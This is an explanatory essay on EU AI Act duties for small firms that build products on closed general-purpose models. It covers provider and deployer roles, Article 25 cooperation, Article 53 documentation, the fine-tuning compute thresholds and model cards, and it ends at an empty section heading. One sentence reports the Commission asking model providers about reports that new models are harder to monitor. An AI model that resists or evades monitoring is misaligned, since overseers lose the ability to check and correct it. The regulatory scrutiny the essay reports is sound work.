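# Safety duties of firms that build products on AI models they cannot inspect

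## Who builds, who uses and what a closed model hides

Many companies that sell AI products did not train the model inside them. They pay for access to a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. They can send the model text and get text back, but the company that trained it keeps its inner workings private. Even so, the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, may require them to test their products, document how those products can fail and help others explain decisions made using them. Some of the information they need for this is known only to the model's maker, and some is not known to anyone.

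A firm of twelve people might sell software to housing associations. When a tenant writes in to report a fault, the software adds the firm's instructions to the letter (rate the urgency from 1 to 5, draft a reply), sends the text to a model that another company runs, and shows the housing association the resulting rating and draft. The firm wrote the instructions, the screens and the code that connects them, but not the model that reads the letter. Suppose the model rates letters in clumsy German as less urgent than letters in fluent German. The firm can discover this by sending in matched pairs of letters, if it thinks to try. It cannot inspect the model to find the cause, and to fix the problem it can only reword the instructions, add its own checks or change supplier.

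### The parties and what each of them knows

The company that trained the model is the **model provider**. It knows what data it used for training, which tests it ran, and which weaknesses it found but did not fix. It does not know about particular uses of the model, such as a housing association in Graz using it to sort boiler complaints.

A **cloud host** runs the model on its computers. The host may be the model provider or a separate company such as Amazon, which sells access to both its own models and other companies' models. The host knows where and when its machines processed the tenant's letter and how long it keeps the logs, but it has little reason to know what the product is for. Whether the host, the model provider or both keep a copy of the letter depends on contracts that the tenant has never seen.

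The twelve-person firm is a **downstream provider**, which means it builds a model into an AI system and offers that system under its own name. It knows its instructions, its code, its test results and what its salespeople promised. The housing association, which uses the system in its work, is the **deployer**. It knows its tenants and buildings, and it can find out whether its staff ever overrule a rating or just accept the ratings without checking them. The tenant, the **affected person**, knows there is a newborn in the flat but may well not know that a model rated the letter.

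*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study that Microsoft helped to fund, describes much the same chain and concludes that no party in it has a complete picture. It gives several reasons why a risk can stay unknown to the organisation that finally uses the system, and each needs a different remedy. A company may know of a risk and keep it confidential, which a contract or a legal duty to share documents can fix. A company may have created a risk without noticing, in which case it has nothing to pass on. Or the risk may come from the combination of parts and appear only when someone uses the finished product. In the housing example, the twelve-person firm is the first party to have the whole combination, and if it does not look for such faults before the sale, probably no one will.

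Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) reach a similar view in *Regulating AI Agents*, which concerns systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. A model provider cannot fully foresee what will go wrong once someone connects its model to particular tools in a particular setting, so it cannot manage all the risk on its own. The firm that builds the system depends on the provider's assurances about how the model behaves. Gardhouse and colleagues also point to American experience with ordinary software, where suppliers sometimes made customers responsible for managing risks over which they had no practical control.

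How to divide the duties is therefore debatable. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes dividing them according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Those who design and train a model should answer for its basic safety and transparency, and those who adapt or use it should answer for risks in their own setting. This works well for easy cases, where the model provider is responsible for the training data and the firm for the wording of the instructions. Responsibility for the bias against clumsy German is harder to assign, because the model provider has the most power to correct it but the firm had the most reason to look for it.

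### What the firm can and cannot see

A closed model is one that customers can query but not inspect. A firm that builds on one sees every input it sends and every output it gets back. It controls some settings, including the standing instructions, the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which sets how random the choice of each word is. Some interfaces also return the probability that the model gave to each word. The firm's other information is what the model provider publishes or sends to its customers: terms of use, notices that an old version will soon be retired, and usually a model card, a document that states a model's uses, test results and limits.

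A firm that builds a product on a closed model does not see the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Nor does the firm see the training data or the internal test results that the model provider chose not to release. Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the firm may get only a summary of it.

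Changes in how the company serves the model are easier to overlook. The company may add filters that block certain topics, instructions that the customer never sees, or a router that sends simple requests to a cheaper model. It may also store the weights at lower numerical precision to save computing power, which can alter some answers. Many model providers sell dated versions that they promise not to retrain, but the filters around a dated version may still change. A firm that tested its product in March therefore cannot be certain it is selling the same product in June. One odd answer does not show that the product has changed, because, as Reed and colleagues note, the exact response of a generative model is unpredictable and hard to reproduce. The firm has to repeat its tests many times to tell a changed model from ordinary variation.

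The most limited form of access to a model is querying it. Some model providers also let firms fine-tune a model through the interface. The firm uploads examples, the provider trains an adjusted version on them, and the firm can query that version but never holds its weights. The provider's own researchers have access to everything, including the training data and the partly trained versions saved during training. Public authorities can now get more access than customers can. Since August 2026, the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for enforcing the rules on models, has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

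With an open-weight model, the firm can download the weights, run them on its own machines and keep one version for as long as it likes, so the model won't change without its knowledge. It can also keep tenants' letters in-house, record the model's internal activity while it reads one, and retrain the model without asking anyone. But the maker often keeps the training data secret and may not have published all its tests. Researchers can trace parts of what happens inside a model, but nobody can tell just by reading the weights why a broken boiler got a 2, and a firm of twelve is unlikely to employ anyone who could try to find out. The firm would also have to run and secure the machines itself instead of leaving that to a host.

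### Why the firm is usually a provider

In everyday speech, the twelve-person firm "deploys" AI. Reed and colleagues also use the word this way, for the business between the model's developer and the final user, and they call the AI Act's different vocabulary unhelpful. Anyone who applies the everyday meaning to the Act will look up the wrong list of duties.

*Article 3* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes in its online guide to the law, defines providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. The definitions treat the system and the model separately. The firm did not develop the model, but it developed the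 system it sells under its own name, so it is that system's provider. It would still be the provider if it hired a contractor to write the code, because the definition covers a firm that "has" a system developed.

The Act calls a firm in this position a "downstream provider", and RTR, the Austrian regulator, explains that the term applies whether the firm supplies the model itself or gets it from someone else. The law firm CMS considers a nearly identical case in *General-purpose AI models* and concludes that a company that builds another company's model into a customer-facing chatbot and sells it under its own brand is the provider of that system, even if it reaches the model only through an interface. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU, as the European Commission confirms in its FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the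 AI Act*. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), which summarises the Commission's final guidelines on the disclosure duties, adds that accidental or unauthorised use in Europe should not be enough by itself to bring a provider under the Act.

One firm can be both a provider and a deployer. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of an organisation that develops a generative system in-house and then uses it to make deepfakes. The twelve-person firm, already a provider, also becomes a deployer when it starts using its own product to sort its support mail. If it buys a finished tool under someone else's brand, say for bookkeeping, and uses it as sold, it is only a deployer of that tool.

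A provider also sets the system's intended purpose, which largely determines how heavy the provider's duties are. The Act defines this purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials, so the twelve-person firm sets part of its own legal burden when it writes its website. Software that sorts repair requests may escape the strictest rules. If the firm offers much the same code for ranking job applicants, it is selling a high-risk AI system. The Act uses this term for systems with certain listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and for safety parts of certain regulated products.

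### Disclosure, documentation and explanation

People often use "transparency" for three duties that require quite different knowledge.

**Disclosure** means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, or that AI generated the content they are seeing. If the housing software answers tenants directly, the firm has to build in such a notice. It can do this without inspecting the model, because it knows that its product uses one. Marking generated text so that other software can detect it is technically harder.

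**Documentation** is written information about a system or model in general, for business customers and authorities. Here the firm depends on the company above it in the chain. The European Commission says in its questions and answers on general-purpose models that a model provider must draw up technical documentation for downstream providers, and for the AI Office and national authorities on request. The provider must also publish a summary of the model's training content. The firm then writes its own documents for its customers, and for the authorities if its system is high-risk. The documentation it receives is bound to be generic. Reed and colleagues observe that a model provider has to document known biases in its data but does not have to predict, and probably could not, how the risks differ between a bank in Frankfurt and a bank in London.

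**Explanation** concerns one decision about one person. The tenant wants to know why her boiler waited nine days. For certain high-risk systems, the AI Act places this duty on the deployer, who will turn to the firm. The firm's files offer little help, because a model card gives average results over thousands of test questions and no reason for one rating. A language model will produce a plausible account of its reasoning on request, but Reed and colleagues, drawing on work by Barez and others, warn that the account need not be true. Secrecy is only part of the obstacle, because even the model provider, which has the weights and the training data, could not reliably say why this boiler got a 2.

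### What counts as a small firm, and when the duties begin

The AI Act made allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises from the start, but gained a general definition of them only in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted the definition from a 2003 Commission recommendation. According to a Council of the EU (2025) document, these enterprises have fewer than 250 employees and either a yearly turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The recommendation counts a firm as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of up to €10 million. The twelve-person firm fits easily, unless a large group owns it, because the group's figures then count too.

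The amendment also created a class of "small mid-caps" just above small and medium-sized firms. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission defines these as firms with fewer than 750 employees and either up to €150 million in turnover or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Smaller firms get simpler ways to comply. For example, all small and medium-sized firms may now set up a simplified quality management system, an option the Act had kept for the very smallest. They still need one if they provide a high-risk system.

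The duties arrive in stages, and the amendment moved the largest group of them back because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What begins | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models released from this date on | Model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office powers to investigate and fine over the model duties | Model providers |
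| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties, including the marking of generated content | Providers and deployers of AI systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking duty for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | Providers of AI systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models released before 2 August 2025 | Model providers |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Providers and deployers of AI systems |
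| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products | Providers and deployers of AI systems |

A high-risk system already on the market when the new requirements start to apply to it does not have to meet them unless its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A firm that builds on a closed model may not know when the design has changed, as a seller of ordinary software would. Neither the amended rule nor the recital that explains it addresses changes that a model provider makes to the model underlying another firm's product.

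## How the EU AI Act divides duties between model makers and the firms that build on them

The AI Act regulates models separately from the products built on them. A model provider must give certain documents to every firm that wants to build its model into a system, whatever the system is for. If the system is high-risk, the firm that provides it is responsible for all of it, including the parts it bought, and Article 25 requires the suppliers of those parts to help. The Act leaves open how much they must help and how far up the supply chain this obligation extends.

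The model duties in Article 53 already apply to newer models. The amended wording of Article 25, which is in the chapter on high-risk systems, has been in force since 27 July 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones its application, along with that of the other high-risk duties, to December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission had wanted to make the start of these duties depend on when the supporting standards were ready. The legislators chose fixed dates, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A firm developing a CV-ranking tool on a closed model today can ask for the Article 53 documents, but anything more depends on its contract.

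### Three ways to become the provider of a high-risk system

The twelve-person firm with the repair-letter software is a provider because it developed its system. Article 25(1) covers companies that take over a system someone else developed. Under the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it does one of three things.

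A firm may put its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. For example, a payroll company may buy a CV-ranking tool and resell it under its own brand. The two companies can still agree in their contract to divide the duties differently.

A firm might make a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that leaves the system high-risk. Under the Act, this is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A recruitment agency that replaces the model inside a CV-ranking tool with a cheaper one could easily be making such a modification.

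A firm also becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk. This is easy to do with software built on general-purpose models. In the settings of the repair-letter product, the housing association could replace the instruction to rate urgency with an instruction to rate applicants for a caretaker's job, then paste in the applications. It would then be the provider of a high-risk recruitment system and would have to carry out a conformity assessment, quite possibly without anyone there having noticed. The rule also covers general-purpose systems, so an employer that sets up an all-purpose chatbot to rank applicants would have the same duty.

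Article 25(1) refers to changing the purpose of a *system*, and a model alone is not a system. A firm that builds a CV-ranking tool on a model has made a new system rather than converted an old one, so its claim to the model provider's help comes from Article 25(4) instead. The line between a model and a system is unclear, though. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission's draft guidance on classification counts interfaces to language models among multi-purpose AI systems. If the final guidance keeps that classification, the company that provides such an interface might owe help under both rules.

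### What the first provider owes the new one, and how it can refuse

When another company takes over a system in one of these ways, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but has to cooperate with its successor. The original Act required it to make available "the necessary information" and reasonably expected technical access, without spelling out either. The 2026 amendment added a list. Where relevant, the first provider must now

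- make available technical documentation that is good enough to assess compliance,
- inform the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and
- give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

In the caretaker example, the twelve-person firm is the first provider. It would owe the housing association its documentation and a test account in which to run sample applications. If the firm knows that the product rates clumsy German lower, it would also owe a warning. The list covers only known failure modes, so a firm that never tested for this has nothing to report. The firm also can't pass on information that the model provider hasn't disclosed.

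The first provider avoids this duty if it "has clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This is fair to the twelve-person firm, which never meant its product for recruitment and could not support that use. But a large company with an all-purpose assistant can use the same exemption to refuse help to every customer at once. A customer who ignores the ban still becomes the provider, with all the duties and no right to assistance.

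Article 25 does not specify where the statement has to appear or how consistent the company has to be about it. The draft classification guidance, which covers a related question, suggests a strict answer. By Paul, Weiss' account, it treats a multi-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its technical documentation, marketing and contract terms. If Article 25 were read the same way, a company that advertised its assistant to recruiters but banned recruitment deep in its terms of use would gain nothing from the ban.

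The amendment also added breaches of Article 25(2), on cooperation between the first and the new provider, and Article 25(4), on written agreements, to the list of offences in Article 99(4). The Act caps fines for these offences at €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

### The written agreement and the two open-source exceptions

Article 25(4) covers the more common case, in which a firm builds a high-risk system from parts that others supply. The firm and each supplier must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the firm needs to comply fully with the Act, based on "the generally acknowledged state of the art". The original list of supplies included AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The amendment added AI models, so the requirement applies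 to a model whether or not it counts as a component.

A firm of twelve people accepts a large model company's standard terms without negotiating. Article 25(4) does not seem to require an individually negotiated contract, so a model provider could presumably comply by offering a standard annex for customers that build high-risk systems. But the wording puts the duty to have an agreement on both parties, so a small firm that sells a CV-ranking tool without one appears to be in breach even if it asked and the supplier refused. In practice, the firm would have to change supplier or leave the market.

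The Act has two open-source exemptions, which cover different providers. Article 25(4) exempts those who offer tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose AI models, to the public under a free and open-source licence. Article 53(2) covers providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, they need not draw up technical documentation for the authorities or information for downstream providers if the licence is free and open-source and the weights, the architecture and information on use are public. This exemption does not extend to models "with systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this class.

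| What the supplier offers | Documents for any firm that builds on it (Article 53) | Written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system (Article 25(4)) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed general-purpose model | Yes | Yes |
| Open-source general-purpose model without systemic risk | No | Yes |
| Open-source general-purpose model with systemic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Other open-source tool, such as a program that extracts text from PDF files | No | No |
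| Other commercial tool | No | Yes |

The oddest result is in the second row, where the maker of a modest open-source model must have a written agreement with the firm that uses it for CVs but owes nothing to the firm that uses it for repair letters. Anyone can download the weights without asking, so the maker may never learn that either firm exists.

Many open-weight models do not qualify as open source in this sense. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) disqualifies licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, require an extra licence above a certain number of users, or require a separate licence for particular commercial uses. Makers that release models under such licences must produce all the documents Article 53 requires. Even a maker whose model qualifies must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because an open licence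 does not necessarily reveal much about the data.

### When changing a model makes a firm a model provider

The Act does not specify when a firm that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties as well. Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm becomes a model provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

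An invented example shows how high that threshold is. A common rule of thumb estimates the computing operations needed for training as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) times the number of tokens (word fragments) processed. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. Suppose the twelve-person firm fine-tunes this model on 40,000 old repair letters of 500 tokens each, going through them three times. The firm would process 60 million tokens and use about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/83,000 of the threshold. To reach the threshold, it would have to train on five trillion tokens, or ten billion such letters.

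The firm may not know how much computing power was used to train the original model, since makers of closed models often keep the figure secret. If the firm cannot estimate it either, the guidelines set a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other model. A firm can therefore face a stricter threshold because its supplier keeps the figure secret. In the example, the fixed threshold is 63 times lower than the one based on the true figure, although the computing power used for the repair letters is still far below it.

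When a firm fine-tunes a model through an interface, either the firm or the model provider might count as the one modifying it. The guidelines leave this to case-by-case assessment and suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. By that standard, the modifier could well be the provider, which keeps the weights and runs the training.

A firm that crosses the threshold has a model provider's duties only for its own modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. Its duties are far greater if the original model carried systemic risk, because the modified model then counts as a systemic-risk model too, and the firm must notify the Commission and assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion, and its *General FAQ* describes cases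 in which a modifier becomes a model provider as exceptional.

A small firm is more likely to become a model provider by accident, without doing any model training. Some model makers outside the EU exclude the EU market in their terms. If such a maker has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU, including as part of other products, and a firm builds the model into a system and sells it there anyway, then under the guidelines the firm counts as the model's provider. The rule that limits a firm's duties to its own modifications would not help, because it has made none. It would have to provide documentation and a training summary for a model whose training it knows nothing about. Reading the licence before downloading the weights is one of the easier precautions a small firm can take.

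Computing power is easy to count, but it measures risk only indirectly. A firm could use a few thousand examples and very little computing power to teach a CV-screening model to prefer graduates of certain universities. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), expect compute thresholds to become worse guides to risk as fine-tuning, small specialised models and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) improve. Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, in *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2025), propose combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the change introduces or amplifies a risk. This test would catch the biased CV model, but a firm could no longer use a short calculation to determine whether it counts as a model provider. That classification matters less for high-risk products, because the firm is responsible for the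 finished system either way.

### Who has to tell whom

Article 25(4) assumes that the provider of a high-risk system knows its suppliers and can sign an agreement with each of them. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines what happens when this assumption fails. Schnurr wrote the paper shortly before the amendment became law, for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series it belongs to, though CERRE states that they are not responsible for its contents.

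Schnurr compares two arrangements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. Under direct agreements, the provider deals separately with every supplier, including its suppliers' suppliers. Under a chain of agreements, it deals only with the companies it buys from, and each of those collects what is needed from the next company up. Suppose a firm builds a CV-ranking tool on an assistant sold by one company, and the assistant runs on a model trained by another. The firm needs contracts with both companies under direct agreements, but under a chain it needs only one with the assistant's seller, who has to get the rest from the model provider.

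Schnurr acknowledges that the wording of Article 25(4) favours direct agreements, because it mentions only the provider of the high-risk system and the third parties that supply it. He still recommends the chain, mainly because direct agreements are often impossible when a firm does not know which companies it depends on. For example, an AI agent that combines several models and searches the web may call a service that nobody chose in advance, and the connection exists only while the program runs. The operator of that service does not know that its search results influenced a hiring decision. Schnurr finds some legal support for the chain in recital 88, in the Act's explanatory preamble, which refers to inputs that the provider has "incorporated" into its system.

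Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider of the high-risk system concerning that system. He thinks suppliers should be able to avoid the duty by ruling out high-risk use in their terms, although Article 25(4), unlike Article 25(2), has no such exception. A supplier could not rely on its own ban if it had marketed its product for high-risk uses or had known of the use and accepted it. Without these limits, he argues, rules meant for high-risk systems would spread to the whole market for digital services, and suppliers might refuse to serve fields such as medicine.

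The chain is the more workable arrangement, but Schnurr's two proposals are hard to reconcile. If only direct suppliers owe help, the assistant's seller must answer the CV firm's questions but has no claim under Article 25(4) against the model provider, which holds most of the answers. Schnurr concedes that the provision is "largely silent" on this part of the chain and asks for guidance. Without that guidance, a model provider that sells through an intermediary could owe less than one that sells directly. The words "concerning that system" are a further obstacle for small firms, because a self-service account with a model provider concerns access to a model in general, and the provider may never have heard of the product.

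Schnurr takes a more balanced view of what a firm may request from a supplier. The supplier has to answer only if the information is necessary for a specific duty under the Act, and the more its part influences the risks of the whole system, the more the firm may ask. If a firm builds a CV-ranking tool in which a language model reads and scores every application, it could request a lot of information about the model but very little about the payment software.

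He also distinguishes information that a firm has to request from information that a supplier should send unasked. Changes to a model belong to the second kind, because a firm cannot ask about an update it has not heard of. Article 53 requires a model provider to keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's life, which under the Commission's guidelines includes everything the provider does to the model after the main training run. But the article does not expressly require the provider to alert firms that have already built on the model.

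Some information, such as details of an unrepaired security weakness, is too sensitive to give to customers. Schnurr suggests having a trusted third party or an authority check this information and keep it confidential. A contract could set up the third-party arrangement, but sending the information to an authority instead of the firm would need further guidance, because Article 25(4) makes the provider of the high-risk system the recipient.

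### Where the duties ought to lie

These readings of Article 25 reflect a dispute about who should carry the burden. One view is that it should fall on the model provider, which controls the model and knows the most about it. Only the provider can retrain a closed model, and one correction reaches every product built on it. If the duties fall downstream, many small firms have to search for the same flaw, each with less information than the company that could remove it. On this view, model providers without such duties would pass the risks on to their customers, as the American software suppliers described by Gardhouse and colleagues did.

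The opposing view is that a model has no particular risk until someone decides what to use it for. The same model can draft a birthday poem or reject a job applicant. The firm that sells the CV-ranking tool chose that use, wrote the instructions, knows who will apply and can decide not to sell the tool. If the model provider had to answer for recruitment, either every model would have to meet recruitment rules or the provider would have to police its customers. Meyers and colleagues add that naming one main responsible party before a product goes on sale avoids duplicate compliance work.

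Meyers and colleagues think, however, that fixed roles do harm after the sale, because unforeseen problems arise between companies and each has reason to blame another. They want every company in the chain to share whatever the others need to resolve an incident. They also point out that, while providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the authorities, the Act does not require providers of other models and the firms that build on those models to tell each other about such incidents. For example, if a model without systemic risk starts to garble names from one language in one firm's product, the Act does not require anyone to warn other firms that use the model.

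Teichmann tries to avoid choosing one end of the chain by dividing duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. But in a case like the clumsy German letters, the criteria point to different companies, and benefit does not settle the question because both companies earn money from the product. Someone still has to decide which criterion counts most. Hacker and Holweg put more weight on cooperation and propose "federated compliance", in which the original provider and the firm that modifies the model share the work, for instance by testing both versions together.

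Under the Act, the firm that chooses how a model is used is responsible for that use, and the firm that knows about the model must help. Whether this is fair to small firms depends largely on what they can do with the help. If a model provider discloses that its model rates letters in clumsy German too low, the twelve-person firm can correct the letters before rating them, send doubtful ones to a person or switch models, so holding it responsible looks reasonable. If the flaw shows up only in rare combinations and no rewording removes it, the firm must either sell a product it knows is faulty or not sell it. Holding the firm responsible can then keep the faulty product off the market, but it puts pressure on the model provider only if enough customers leave.

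### What the amendment spares small firms

The amendment extended several reliefs for small and medium-sized enterprises. Many of these reliefs also apply to small mid-caps, which are slightly larger firms. Most of the reliefs concern high-risk systems.

- **Technical documentation.** Small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps may provide it in a simplified manner, on a form that the Commission has to create. The private bodies that carry out some conformity assessments must accept the form.
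- **Quality management.** All providers may scale their quality management system to their size, as long as they keep the rigour needed for compliance. The simplified system for small and medium-sized firms is closed to those with "partner" or "linked" enterprises. A start-up in which a larger company holds a quarter of the shares can lose the option this way.
- **Fines.** Where the Act sets both an amount and a percentage of turnover, the lower one is the maximum for small firms, and now for small mid-caps too. For a firm with a turnover of €1.2 million, a cap of €15 million or 3% comes to €36,000.
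- **Staff training.** Every provider and deployer, of whatever size, must now take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council justified the change partly by the burden on smaller companies.
- **Supervised testing.** Each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out new systems under an authority's supervision, by 2 August 2027. The AI Office may open another for the whole EU, with priority for smaller firms.

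The EU-wide sandbox is for systems that the AI Office supervises, which are mostly those whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the model. A small firm that builds on another company's model would have to apply to a national sandbox instead.

These relief measures reduce paperwork and penalties, which helps a twelve-person firm, but they give it no more information about the model. Even on a simplified form, the firm still has to describe a system whose main component it cannot inspect.

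### Complaints, information requests and missing contract terms

The AI Office enforces model makers' duties, while a national authority usually supervises a small firm's product. If the national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model inside, Article 75(3) of the Act lets it ask the AI Office to enforce access to that information. The information then goes to the authority, and not necessarily to the firm under investigation.

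A firm that does not get the Article 53 documents can complain to the European Commission under Article 89(2). The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, describes the procedure. The firm completes and signs a form, in any official EU language, explaining why it qualifies as a downstream provider and why it believes the model provider broke Articles 53 to 55. It can also complain about the copyright policy, the training summary and, for models with systemic risk, evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity.

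Two features limit the channel's value. It does not cover Article 25, so once that article's duty applies, a firm whose model provider refuses the written agreement will have to complain elsewhere, probably to a national authority. The firm must also give its name. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but a supplier may easily recognise the firm from its description of its product and the documents it lacks, and the firm may have no good alternative to that supplier. The announcement mentions no complaint received, though an outsider might not hear of one because complaints are confidential.

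On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He reads them as the end of a cooperative phase, since the office now expects providers to have their documentation ready.

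*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic in November about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines if necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what model providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. A small firm that builds on a model must likewise rely on what the provider declares in the model card, and is much less likely than the EU to gain the means to check it.

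Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to recommend free, voluntary model terms for the written agreement, which would spare small firms from drafting demands that a large supplier can ignore. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published any. The amendment added AI models to the duty itself but not to the sentence on model terms, which still lists only tools, services, components and processes. Terms for related purposes exist. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are for public bodies that buy a finished system, and the Commission describes them as a working document, not its official position. A private set, SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), includes a clause on third parties that supply providers, but it predates the amendment by almost two years.

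## The documents a model maker passes on

A firm that builds on a closed model relies on its own tests and on the documents that the model provider publishes or must supply under Article 53 of the AI Act. Even after reading all of these documents, the firm may not know how often the model misjudges its customers' letters.

### From two pages to 28,000 words

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. They took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply datasheets that show how a component performs under different test conditions. A model card would give the model's version and licence, its intended uses, the uses its makers advised against, and the test results.

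The results mattered most, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted makers to break them down by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and sex together, because a good average can hide a serious fault. They pointed to medicine, where all-male trials had led to women receiving overdoses. Their two sample cards described a model that detects smiling faces and one that detects toxic comments. Each model does one job, so its makers can work out in advance which groups to test. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot do this for every product that customers might build.

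Mitchell and colleagues intended the cards for readers including developers, firms that build products on a model, policymakers, and affected people who might use a card to seek a remedy. Their template allows for cases where makers cannot describe the training data, and they did not want cards to force companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

Model cards came into wider use. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,000 cards and found that having one moderately increased a model's downloads, which gives makers some commercial reason to write them. But *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model's outputs affect.

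The leading companies now publish much longer documents, often called system cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards* presents 28 recent ones as trading cards so that readers can compare them. It lists the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. The collection includes nine OpenAI cards dated between April 2025 and September 2026, so a firm that moved to each new model would have had a new card to study about every two months.

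Part of the growth probably comes from governments' interest in extreme risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that policymakers in the US, the EU and elsewhere have required makers to set and disclose thresholds for unacceptable risk. Evidence that a model stays below a threshold for biological weapons matters to a government but is of little use to a firm that sorts repair letters. Long documents can also omit basic facts. Six of the 13 companies in the index, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

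### What the Act reserves for authorities

Two annexes to the AI Act set the minimum contents of the documents that Article 53 requires. *Annex XI* (2024) covers the technical documentation that a model provider must keep ready for the AI Office and national authorities. *Annex XII* covers what downstream providers receive.

| Item | Annex XI (authorities, on request) | Annex XII (downstream providers) |
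|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable types of system | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy and licence | Yes | Yes |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | No | Yes |
| Interaction with other hardware and software, and software versions | No | Yes |
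| Technical means of building the model into a system | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the data, and how the provider curated it | Yes | Yes |
| Amount and main characteristics of the data, and how the provider obtained it | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect unsuitable data sources and biases | Yes | No |
| Training process, design choices and the reasons for them | Yes | No |
| Computing power, training time and energy | Yes | No |
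| Evaluation results | In detail only for models with systemic risk | No |

Annex XII mostly lists what an engineer needs to connect the model to a product. A model provider could supply every item without giving a single test result. Article 53 also sets a more general standard, that the documents must give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. It is hard to see how a firm could understand a model's limitations without error rates, but neither the article nor the annex mentions them, and a provider may well treat the list as sufficient.

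### The Model Documentation Form

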